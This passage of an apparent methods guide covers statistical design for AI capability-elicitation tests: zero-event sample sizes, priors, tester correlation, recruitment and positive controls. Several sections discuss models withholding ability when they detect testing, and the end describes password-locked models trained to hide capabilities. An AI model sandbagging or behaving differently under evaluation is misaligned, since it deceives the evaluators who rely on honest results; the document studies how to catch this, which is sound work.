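In the zero-event plan, the detection power equals the confidence of the upper bound, because both come from setting (1 − *p\**)^*n* equal to 0.1. An evaluator who plans for 90 percent power and sees no events can therefore say with 90 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A 95 percent bound from the same trials would be 1.3 in 1,000, which is above the threshold.

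The chance that an acceptable model passes is calculated separately from the power. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of *p\**, all 2,302 testers fail with probability 0.9999^2302, or 79 percent, so the experiment wrongly rejects about one such model in five. At 5 in 10,000, which is still acceptable, the model passes only 32 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of passing, the rate has to be below about 1 in 22,000. A developer told only that the plan has 90 percent power may not realise how far below *p\** a model's rate has to be to have a good chance of passing.

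The word "power" adds to the confusion. In statistics it usually means the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, the null hypothesis is that the rate is too high, so power in the usual sense is the probability that a model passes. The test's significance level is the 10 percent chance of passing a model at *p\**. Mayo (2018), in *Tour I Power*, a chapter on the philosophy of statistics, insists that power is meaningless without a stated value of the quantity being tested, because power changes with that value.

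Kaur uses "power" in another sense, to mean the chance of detecting a difference between two models. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, has 22.6 percent power to distinguish a model with a 1 percent harm rate from one with a 0.5 percent rate. The same 520 prompts have a 99.5 percent chance of producing at least one harmful response from a single model with a 1 percent rate. Comparing two models at these rates with 80 percent power would take about 3,679 prompts for each, while bounding one model's rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 299.

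Detection power also differs from the probability that a passing model is acceptable, which depends on the mix of models tested. Suppose a hundred models go through the 2,302-trial plan, half with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and half with a rate of 1 in 10,000. About 5 of the first group and 40 of the second would pass, so 11 percent of the passing models would have the higher rate. If ninety of the hundred had the higher rate, more than half of the passing models would have it, with the same plan and power.

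After the experiment, the upper bound is more useful than the power. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. For one subgroup, the investigators reported "no increase in intracranial or fatal bleeding", but their 95 percent interval was compatible with an 87 percent increase. Schmidt recommends choosing the largest tolerable increase, such as 25 percent, and concluding that the drug is safe only if the whole interval lies below it. In an elicitation experiment, *p\** serves as this threshold. Schmidt also advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, because this adds nothing to the test. With zero events, the calculation would be useless, because at a true rate of zero the chance of seeing an event is zero however many trials the evaluator runs.

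### Plans that allow events

An evaluator can reject fewer acceptable models by running more trials and allowing a small number of events. Factories have long used such plans to inspect batches of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, defines a plan by the number of items to sample and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample may contain for the batch to pass. A curve then shows the probability that a batch passes at each true defect rate. Inspectors also agree on a defect rate that should normally pass, and calculate the "producer's risk", which is the probability that a batch at that rate fails.

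Each plan in the table below has 90 percent detection power when the event rate, *p\**, is one in a thousand. To find *n* for a plan that allows one event, the evaluator adds the probability of exactly one event, *n* × *p\** × (1 − *p\**)^(*n* − 1), to the probability of none, and increases *n* until the sum is 0.1 or less.

| Events allowed | Trials | Passes if the rate is 5 in 10,000 | Passes if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
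|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,302 | 32% | 79% |
| 1 | 3,889 | 42% | 94% |
| 2 | 5,321 | 50% | 98% |

Allowing one event requires almost 1,600 more trials and reduces wrongful rejections of a model with an event rate of 1 in 10,000 from 21 percent to 6 percent. Rates closer to the threshold require many more trials. To pass a model with a rate of 5 in 10,000 and fail one with a rate of 1 in 1,000, each at least 90 percent of the time, an evaluator would need about 20,100 trials and an allowance of 14 events.

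The extra trials are essential. If an evaluator runs 2,302 trials, sees one event and then decides to tolerate it, the changed plan would pass a model at *p\** 33 percent of the time, so its detection power is 67 percent. As Mayo describes, reducing one kind of error at a fixed sample size always increases the other.

One event in 3,889 trials and none in 2,302 support the same claim with the same confidence. But a success also provides information that the count does not capture, which matters when the capability is dangerous. The transcript shows how the person did it, and anyone who obtains that method may succeed far more often than one time in a thousand. Kaur makes a related point about harmful outputs that an evaluator can reproduce. They show that the model can produce the output, which a clean result can't rule out. A zero-event plan is therefore better when one success would give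 others a method they could repeat. Allowing events makes more sense when successes depend on luck or on a rare talent that others cannot copy. For the capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator could allow one event but specify that the claim fails if other novices can repeat the success from its transcript.

### Setting the power from the costs of error

The power should depend on how bad each of the two errors is, so neither 90 percent nor 95 percent is right for every claim. An evaluator can derive the power from Kaur's rule that a model can be released only if the result divides the prior odds of elevated risk, *O*, by at least *L* × *O*, where *L* is how many times worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. The preprint comes from the research arm of a security company and describes its mathematics as elementary. Its sample sizes are correct and easy to recompute from the formulas.

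The rule compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the event rate is *p\**. Under acceptable risk, it is some lower rate, *p*₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For a clean result it is

Λ = [(1 − *p\**) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds *O* by Λ gives the odds after the experiment. The rule permits release when those odds are no more than 1/*L*, the point at which releasing the model and delaying it have the same expected loss. Λ must therefore be at most 1/(*L* × *O*) for release.

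The numerator of Λ is the chance of missing a model at *p\**, and the denominator is the chance of passing one at *p*₀. The 2,302-trial plan has a 10 percent chance of missing a model at *p\** and a 79 percent chance of passing one at 1 in 10,000, so a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by about 7.9. If acceptable models almost always pass, the required power is roughly 1 − 1/(*L* × *O*), which is about 90 percent when *L* × *O* is 10 and about 99 percent when it is 100.

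For a *p\** of one in a thousand, the exact requirements depend heavily on *p*₀.

| Clean result must divide the odds by | Acceptable rate (*p*₀) | Trials | Chance of a clean result at *p*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 10,000 | 4,602 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,558 | 77% |
| 100 | 5 in 10,000 | 9,204 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,115 | 60% |

Kaur's published sample sizes set *p*₀ at half of *p\**, because a 50 percent reduction in harm is what safety reports most often claim. A clean result in 9,204 trials would be strong evidence, but the last column shows that a model at the supposedly acceptable rate would produce one only 1 percent of the time. Kaur's formula determines how strong the evidence from a clean result is, and an evaluator also has to check how likely that result is. Setting *p*₀ further below *p\** makes an acceptable model more likely to pass, as does allowing events.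 With *p*₀ at 1 in 10,000, one event multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about ten, and the evaluator needs about 2,560 additional clean trials to cancel it. A plan with 7,673 trials and at most one event would still divide the odds by a hundred, and it would pass an acceptable model 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a plan that allows no events.

A test can count in the model's favour even if an event occurs. One of Kaur's examples uses 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. If only one response is harmful, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about seven, because that rate would be expected to produce about five harmful responses.

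The rule's weak points are the prior odds and the loss ratio. Suppose an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay and *p*₀ is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who starts from even odds needs 5,115 clean trials. If the prior probability of elevated risk is 10 percent, 2,675 trials are enough, and they give a detection power of 93 percent. A developer who puts the prior odds at one to a hundred needs no trials, because the threshold for Λ is then 1. The developer could reach that conclusion just by being confident in its own model, so the prior odds need as much outside scrutiny as *p\**.

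Considering only two rates is another simplification. A model's event rate could be 7 in 10,000 or 3 in 1,000, and the evaluator usually has some uncertainty across the whole range. Mayo reports a similar complaint from the statistician Stephen Senn, who calls it "ludicrous" to assume that a drug has either no effect or a clinically relevant one.

### Starting from a range of possible rates

A Bayesian analysis represents that uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible event rates, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and *n* + 1, and the probability that the rate is at or above *p\** is

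(1 − *p\**)^(*n* + 1)

This is the zero-event formula with one extra trial, so the evaluator needs 2,301 clean trials, one fewer than before, to say there is a 90 percent probability that the rate is below one in a thousand. This Bayesian claim is about the rate itself. Most readers wrongly interpret a 90 percent confidence bound the same way.

Before anyone has run a trial, the uniform prior gives a 99.9 percent probability that the rate is above one in a thousand, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The Jeffreys prior, also common, places more weight near 0 and near 100 percent. A clean result rules out the upper end and leaves the weight near zero, so about 1,350 clean trials would support the same 90 percent claim. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters in small samples. After ten clean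 trials, the 95 percent upper bound is 23.8 percent with the uniform prior, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero with other priors from the same family.

Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using what is already known. In their example, a new dye for medical scans replaces one that causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new dye has had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on its reaction rate. They then assume a prior with the old dye's rate as its average and a 95 percent chance that the new rate is below 75 in 10,000. With this prior, the same 167 patients give an upper bound of 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the first bound.

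That result came mostly from the prior. The beta distribution that fits those two modest-sounding beliefs also puts about two-thirds of its probability on rates below one in a million, which neither belief specifies. If an evaluator used this prior for the capture-the-flag claim, the probability that the rate is below one in a thousand would start at 88 percent, and about two dozen trials without a success would raise it to 90 percent. With the uniform prior, reaching 90 percent takes 2,301 such trials.

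Doctors had a long record with the old dye and a reason to expect the new one to be similar. An evaluator may have test results for an earlier model, but newer models are usually more capable, so failures to elicit the capability from the earlier model are weak evidence about the new one. For a claim that supports a release, the uniform prior is a sensible default because the result then depends almost entirely on the trials. Anyone who prefers a more favourable prior can publish the results under both priors and explain the preference.

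An evaluator can avoid choosing a prior by following Eddings's letter and publishing the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data at each possible rate. Readers then apply their own priors. Winkler replied that many readers could not do the calculation and that somebody usually has to make a decision. He wanted experimenters to commit to a prior as well, and to show how other reasonable priors would change the decision. For a clean result, the evaluator only has to publish the number of trials, *n*, because the likelihood function is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

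A cautious upper bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a probability of less than 2 percent that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean instead, with a prior informed by medical experts, gave 5.3 percent. The rule of three gave a high estimate of the false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating the upper bound from a small test of an old model as that model's actual event rate, and then concluding that a new model is no worse.

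The full posterior is also better for forecasting how many people will succeed after release. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts, after *n* trials with no successes, is *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1). If all 2,302 testers fail and 5,000 similar people then make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68 percent.

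## Dividing the trials among testers

Recruiting 2,302 people for a day each is expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to have 23 people make 100 attempts each, which gives almost the same total. Suppose a trial is now a 20-minute session in a blank chat, and the evaluator has enough equivalent capture-the-flag exercises that nobody repeats one. The formula for the number of trials assumes that attempts are independent, but 100 attempts by one person are not.

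### Why one person's attempts are alike

People differ in skill, so a tester who has failed ten times will probably fail the eleventh time too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using the company's model Beam and ten using a competitor, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1 instead of 6.6. Reflection AI left out a twenty-first participant who didn't finish. When ability is this concentrated, one dropout can change the result, so evaluators should decide beforehand how to count people who quit.

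Skill at using AI varies as well. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 players who had a chat assistant during a 24-hour university capture-the-flag event. Among players with neither security nor AI expertise, 85 percent solved at most one challenge, while 91 percent of those with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise solved several. The screening questionnaire in the running example covers only security, so it would admit both groups.

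Testers also reuse their own ideas. Some of the weakest players repeatedly gave the assistant the whole challenge in the same chat, which worked 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices overall. The earlier replies stayed in the chat, so the new attempts weren't fresh starts. Other players learned as they went. One with no security experience kept asking the assistant to explain concepts, used the answers in later challenges, and finished second in that experience group. A tester who learns this way is more likely to succeed on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

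Finally, testers talk to one another. If one wrongly announces that the flag must be in the image file, the other 22 may spend the afternoon searching it.

### The design effect and the beta-binomial model

The intra-tester correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one person's attempts are than attempts by different people. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of success and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails. If θ is a person's chance of success on one attempt and *s* is the average of θ over the class, then ρ is the variance of θ divided by *s*(1 − *s*).

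Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts per person. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts they are supposedly worth. With ρ at 0.1 and a hundred attempts each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and 2,300 attempts are worth 211. At a true rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one event in 211 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^211, or 19 percent. The evaluator who planned for 90 percent detection power would have 19 percent.

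This shortcut misuses the design effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, study repeated answers from a language model, which have the same statistical structure. They show that the design effect is exact for the precision of the success rate, but the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of θ. Kaur calls putting the reduced number into the binomial formula a heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model instead.

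That model assumes that θ varies across people according to a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The average of θ is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). An average of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1 therefore require *a* = 0.009 and *b* = 8.991. The chance that one tester fails all *m* attempts is the product

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)

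Each factor is the chance that a tester fails an attempt after failing all the earlier ones. The chance of success is 1 in 1,000 on the first attempt but only 1 in 12,000 on the hundredth, because 99 failures are good evidence that the tester lacks the skill. The product of the hundred factors, 0.977, is the chance that one tester fails every attempt. The chance that all 23 testers fail is 0.977^23, or 59 percent, so the detection power is 41 percent.

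The two answers differ because successes come in clusters. In this model, testers who succeed at all do so 4.4 times on average in their hundred attempts. A few succeed much more often, so a success picked at random would belong to a tester with about 11 successes on average. The design effect comes out close to 11 because it is based on variance, which gives large clusters extra weight. But an experiment that rejects the claim at the first success only needs one tester who succeeds at all, so the right divisor for it is 4.4. The 2,300 attempts are then worth about 520 independent ones, which gives the 41 percent.

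The beta-binomial model is sounder for rare events because it calculates the probability of zero events directly, but it still assumes a particular shape for the distribution of skill. Other distributions with the same average rate and correlation can give very different power. If about 1 percent of people succeed on one attempt in ten and everyone else always fails, the power is only 20 percent, because four panels in five would contain nobody with the skill. If one person in 10,000 always succeeds and everyone else has a chance of 9 in 10,000, the power is 87 percent. These are the lowest and highest values possible for that average and correlation. An evaluator can use the beta-binomial figure for planning and publish the lowest value beside it.

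Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from an experiment with no events. The evaluator can estimate it from a pilot with easier exercises, using a method that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated judgements by language models. Suppose testers make ten attempts each and succeed 20 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the variance of the testers' individual success rates would be 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. If the observed variance is 0.0304, the design effect is 0.0304/0.016 = 1.9, so ρ is 0.9/9 = 0.1. Pooling items of different kinds would distort the estimate, according to the paper, so the pilot exercises should be equally difficult.

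The correlation between a tester's attempts, ρ, may differ between easy exercises and hard ones, where fewer people have any chance of succeeding. For 23 testers with a hundred attempts each, the beta-binomial power is 80 percent if ρ is 0.01, 41 percent if it is 0.1 and 19 percent if it is 0.3. Evaluators using Kaur's reporting template are expected to report ρ or an upper bound on it. If no tester succeeds, they can only give a bound based on other data.

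### When the claim is about people

If the claim is about the share of people who could succeed, each person's hundred attempts count as a single trial. If all 23 testers fail, the upper bound at 90 percent confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/23), so up to 9.5 percent of the class could still succeed within a hundred attempts. To claim that fewer than one person in a thousand could, the evaluator needs 2,302 testers. Giving each tester more attempts extends the claim to more persistent people, but it doesn't reduce the number of testers required.

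This calculation does not require an estimate of ρ. It also makes no assumption about how one person's attempts are related, so it still applies if testers learn or repeat their mistakes.

Few studies of people using AI are large enough to show that a class of people cannot elicit a capability. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than a thousand. Even if all 110 had used the model, leaving no comparison group, and all had failed, the share of the class able to succeed could still be as high as 2.1 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

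### More people or more attempts

The table shows four ways to divide 2,300 attempts among testers, with ρ = 0.1. The last column gives the upper bound, at 90 percent confidence, on the share of people who could succeed within the stated number of attempts.

| People | Attempts each | Power at 1 in 1,000 attempts | Share who could succeed, if all testers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
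| 230 | 10 | 80% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 23 | 69% | 2.3% |
| 23 | 100 | 41% | 9.5% |

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more people is always better. Further attempts by the same people quickly become less useful. Bay and Yearick show that, for estimating a success rate, any number of attempts from one source gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent attempts, which is ten here. The chance of at least one success keeps rising with more attempts per person, but slowly. Giving the 23 testers 200 attempts each instead of 100 raises the power from 41 to 48 percent, while doubling the number of testers raises it to 65 percent.

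Evaluators also pay to recruit people, though, so the cheapest plan may give each tester several attempts. Suppose recruiting and screening a tester costs $40 and each attempt costs $10. To test a claim about the rate per attempt with 90 percent power under the beta-binomial model, the evaluator could pay for 2,302 people with one attempt each ($115,100), 330 people with ten each ($46,200) or 101 people with a hundred each ($105,040). Ten attempts each is about the cheapest plan at these prices.

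Suppose an evaluator wants to show that fewer than one person in a thousand has the skill. This takes at least 2,302 testers, however many attempts each makes, but giving each tester fewer attempts may lower the total cost. If skilled people succeed on one attempt in twenty, nearly all of them would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts, and the evaluator would need 2,316 testers at a cost of $2.4 million. With twenty attempts each, only 64 percent of skilled testers would succeed at least once, so the evaluator would need 3,589 testers, but the cost would fall to about $860,000. The saving depends on the guess about how often skilled people succeed. If they succeed on only one attempt in a hundred, the cheaper plan has a power of 48 percent.

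### How recruitment limits the claim

Even with a random draw and a screening questionnaire, as in the running example, some eligible people will decline to take part. If only a fifth accept, the upper bound applies only to the fifth of the class who would take part.

Most researchers don't recruit a random sample. Paskov and colleagues found that studies mainly used whoever was convenient to recruit, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Researchers studying malicious actors cannot recruit them at all, so they use students or professionals whose motives differ from an attacker's.

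Volunteers are likely to be more motivated than the average member of the class. If they are also at least as able, their failures are stronger evidence than the same number of failures by randomly chosen people, but the evaluator can't calculate how much stronger. Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour hacking contest in which all the players, including the novices, were volunteers. Three-quarters of the players were studying computer science or cybersecurity.

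Paid contractors are easier to manage because the evaluator can require attendance, confidentiality and complete logs. But contractors paid by the hour earn the same wage whether or not they succeed, so the prize for the flag is an important incentive. People who do AI-related piecework for a living may also be much better with chatbots than the class of people the claim is about. A result from contractors describes the people one supplier could provide at one rate of pay.

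Testers recruited through referrals may produce correlated results even if each makes only one attempt, because friends have similar backgrounds and can compare notes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated users with real ones, recruited participants mainly through the online platform Prolific. In Nigeria, where Prolific had limited availability, it used snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know.

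An evaluator can also divide the class into strata, such as levels of skill, and recruit a set number from each. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise, because lone actors, organised groups and insiders benefit from AI in different ways. But making a claim at one in a thousand for each stratum requires 2,302 people from each. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves more generally that measuring an AI model's average performance in several unrelated settings takes a number of tests roughly proportional to the number of settings. If the settings overlap enough, an evaluator can draw one sample that covers them all and reweight it for each. By the same reasoning, one sample of testers could support claims about two overlapping regions, but a sample of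 novices can't support a claim about experts.

Recruiting extra people from the most able stratum makes sense if the evaluator expects successes to come from there. Suppose 5 percent of the class write programs as a hobby, and only they have any chance of success. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 across the class is then 2 percent among the hobbyists, and testing 114 of them gives the same 90 percent power as testing 2,302 people from the whole class. The smaller sample is enough only if the other 95 percent would always fail. Without that assumption, oversampling hobbyists raises the upper bound. If the evaluator recruits 1,151 hobbyists and 1,151 others, and all of them fail, the upper bound for the class is 1.9 in 1,000, because only half of the sample represents 95 percent of the class.

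Some evaluators would test only experts, which assumes that ability lies on a single scale, so that novices can't do anything experts can't. Tang and colleagues had three players with at least intermediate security knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them solved at most one challenge, fewer than most players with the opposite profile. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but their results are a reason to select testers for skill with AI as well as subject knowledge.

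Typical novices may be too weak a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory study, planned its sample around expected success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with a model. It warns that its results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". People also get better at using AI. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI might fail at a task now and succeed after six months of learning the tools. Evaluators can measure AI experience at recruitment or give everyone the same training, but if they train the testers, their claim is about trained novices.

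### Keeping trials independent

Each trial needs a blank chat and, because some chat products remember earlier conversations, a new account or one with the memory switched off. If the evaluator controls the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), each trial should use a new one. These steps stop the software from carrying anything over between trials, but trials by the same tester remain correlated because the tester remembers earlier ones.

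The main risk between testers is that they communicate with each other. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested staggering schedules, recruiting testers from places far apart, restricting laptops and blocking websites. Some also offered an amnesty after the study, so that participants would admit to breaking the rules and their data could be excluded. For a negative result, the evaluator should decide on exclusions without knowing who succeeded, because excluding one tester who succeeded by cheating could make a failed claim look supported. Giving each tester a different flag also makes copied answers easy to spot.

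In a zero-event plan, testers who copy a success do little harm, because the first success has already defeated the claim. Shared failures do more harm, because they make many people's attempts fail for the same reason. Real attackers do share notes, so if the threat is an online community, each trial has to be a whole community's effort, and the evaluator needs many separate communities.

Something the evaluator supplies to everyone can also make the testers fail together. If the tutorial recommends a poor way of prompting, all 2,302 people could fail because of it, so testers should receive only the help that the class would have. The model may also change during the experiment. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through the experiment,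 the later testers all use a model that refuses more requests, and their failures don't count towards a claim about the first version. The evaluator needs a fixed version that the provider agrees to keep available.

### AI agents as testers

An evaluator could run thousands of AI agents overnight for less than the cost of recruiting a few hundred people. The agents could imitate novices or try to solve the exercise as well as they can.

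Evidence suggests that language models don't imitate human users well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models acting as users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. The paper concludes that claims about real users need separate tests with people. *Lost in Simulation* calls simulated users unreliable proxies in its subtitle.

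Testers who are too similar especially weaken a claim about rare successes, because the unusual person who would find the flag is the one most likely to be missing. A thousand simulated novices based on one model share its knowledge and habits, so statistically they may be closer to one tester making a thousand attempts than to a thousand testers.

Researchers sometimes check a simulation against human data and then rely on it for further studies, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". The paper reviews several such checks, including correlating the effects found in people with those found in models and comparing the distributions of their answers. A simulation could pass these checks and still be wrong about the most capable person in a thousand. To check its accuracy for people that rare, the evaluator would need thousands of human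 testers, who could have provided the result without a simulation.

Agents working at full effort often outperform novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked with language models for up to 13 hours and often did worse than the models did alone. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents, based on Claude models available in 2025, on the same challenges as the human players. The best agent would have placed second in the competition. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in fees.

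An agent's failure is a conservative substitute for a human's only on tasks where agents do better than people. In the same competition, people solved reverse-engineering challenges (working out how a program functions without its source code) about 10 percentage points more often than the agents did. Newer agents may have closed that gap, but an evaluator would have to show this for the exercise in question before counting an agent's failure as a novice's failure.

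Agents are more useful before the human trials begin, when they can cheaply find broken exercises and leaked flags. If an agent solves an exercise, the evaluator knows that the model has the capability and can study how much of the agent's method a novice could have come up with.

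## Checking that the experiment could have found the capability

The calculations so far assumed that a capable tester could succeed and that the evaluator would notice the success. When all 2,302 testers fail, the evaluator therefore has to rule out causes other than their lack of ability. The form that collects flags may have rejected correct ones, the chat window may have cut off long replies, or the model may have given worse answers because it detected that it was being tested.

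### Missed events and blind experiments

A fault that affects trials separately does much less damage than one that affects them all together. Suppose human graders judge the testers' work and, independently each time, overlook one success in five. A trial then produces a recorded event with probability 0.8 × *p\**, which is 8 in 10,000 if the true rate is one in a thousand. With that rate in the zero-event formula, 90 percent detection power requires

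ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.001) = 2,877.1

trials, so the evaluator needs 2,878 people instead of 2,302. Dividing the original number by the share of events that the graders catch gives the same answer.

Now suppose that the grading is perfect but the whole experiment has a 20 percent chance of being blind, meaning that no trial can produce a recorded event. Perhaps a tool that every tester needs is broken, or the model withholds the capability from all of them. If *b* is the chance of blindness, the experiment catches a model at *p\** only when it isn't blind and at least one event occurs. Its detection power is

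(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − *p\**)^*n*]

With 2,302 trials, the power is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. More trials bring the term in square brackets closer to 1, so the power approaches 80 percent but can never exceed it.

| Trials | Power with no faults | Graders miss 20% of events | 20% chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| 2,878 | 94% | 90% | 76% |
| 4,603 | 99% | 97% | 79% |
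| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80% |

To reach 90 percent power, an evaluator has to get *b* below 10 percent. If it is 5 percent, 2,943 trials are enough.

A scorer that catches 80 percent of successes on average can miss some of the successes in an experiment or all of them. Suppose there are five equally common routes to a dangerous answer and the grading guide overlooks one. If successful testers each find their own route, the guide misses about one success in five, and running more trials compensates. If the model leads them all to the same route, there is a 20 percent chance that the guide misses every success, however many trials are run. Software that checks for an exact flag is more likely to miss every success, for example because someone reset the exercise and didn't update the flag in the checker.

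### Running a positive control

A positive control is a model or task where the capability is known to be present, which the evaluator uses to check that the procedure can find it. The simplest kind tests only the scoring. Staff pose as testers and submit correct flags, and the evaluator checks that each one is scored as an event. For work that needs grading, experts write successful answers that take different approaches, and the evaluator mixes them in with the testers' work so that graders can't tell which are which. If the graders catch all of 20 planted successes, the evaluator can say with 90 percent confidence that they catch at least 89 percent of such successes. Assuming that graders catch only 89 percent raises the number of trials needed to 2,583. False alarms are less of a problem than missed events, because someone can recheck the few trials scored as events, while missed events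 are hidden among thousands of failures.

To test the rest of the procedure, the evaluator needs a reference model that people in the class are known to succeed with. Extra testers from the same class use it for the same eight hours, in the same chat window, with the same instructions and scoring. Nobody tells them or the on-site staff that their model is different. If half of novices can find the flag with the reference model, the chance that ten of them all fail is only about one in a thousand, so ten failures would point to a fault in the procedure.

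The reference could be a more capable model, the target model with its safeguards off, or a copy of the target that the developer has trained on correct solutions. If few novices reach the flag with any available model, the evaluator can use an easier exercise, which checks the equipment and instructions but not the hardest step.

Evaluators should run controls throughout the experiment, because an update can break a tool after the trials begin. If a control fails, every trial since the last successful control is suspect. The plan should state in advance which control results would invalidate the trials. Otherwise, an evaluator who likes the outcome may explain away a failed control.

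A control only reduces the chance of the kinds of blindness it can detect. Suppose the 20 percent chance of blindness consists of 10 percent for broken equipment and 10 percent for a target model that withholds its ability. Success with a different model rules out broken equipment but leaves an 11 percent chance (0.1/0.9) that the target is withholding. The control therefore raises the detection power of 2,302 trials from 72 to 80 percent, and more trials cannot raise it above 89 percent.

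### Telling capable models from incapable ones

A procedure that reports an event whatever the model can do would pass any positive control. Kaur therefore uses two rates. The first, *q*₁, is the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a model with elevated risk, and *q*₀ is the same chance for a model with acceptable risk. The evidence in one negative trial is

κ = log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

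measured in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the risk is elevated.

The failed expert campaign described earlier had success rates of 0.9 against unacceptable models and 0.1 against acceptable ones, so its failure divided the odds by nine and provided 3.17 bits of evidence. If the rates were 0.9 and 0.85, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5 and provide 0.58 bits. Five independent failures of this weaker procedure would provide 2.92 bits, still less than one failure of the stronger one. If both rates were 0.9, a failure would provide no evidence. A procedure might succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models because a lenient grader gives credit for vague plans. An attack success rate includes only *q*₁, the rate against unacceptable models, so it can't reveal this problem.

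The same measure works for an entire experiment. With rates of 1 in 1,000 for a dangerous model and 1 in 10,000 for an acceptable one, the clean result from 2,302 testers divided the odds that the model is dangerous by 7.9, which is 3.0 bits. If there is a 20 percent chance that the experiment was blind to the capability, the factor falls to 3.0, or 1.6 bits. The factor cannot exceed five, however many people take part and even if an acceptable model never produces an event, because a blind experiment, which happens one time in five, comes out clean for a dangerous model too.

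According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that have the capability, but almost none publish the elicitation rates they measure. The rate for acceptable models, *q*₀, is harder to estimate because the evaluator would need a model known to be acceptable. The evaluator can use an upper bound on *q*₀ instead, which cannot overstate the evidence. The more serious weakness is that *q*₁ is measured on the reference model. If the target model behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured rate is too high for the target, and the negative result is weaker evidence than the formula gives.

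### Models trained to hide a capability

Researchers have tested elicitation methods on models in which they had hidden an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to confirm that the ability was still there, and measured how much of it each method recovered without the password.

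Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked well when correct solutions were available. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on answers from a weaker model raised scores above that model's own, but often left them far below the hidden level. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked model's own correct answers, recovered most of the coding ability if the model could already solve some problems. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reward. The weaker results without correct solutions are a concern for tests of dangerous skills, because few experts may be able or willing to write good solutions for them.

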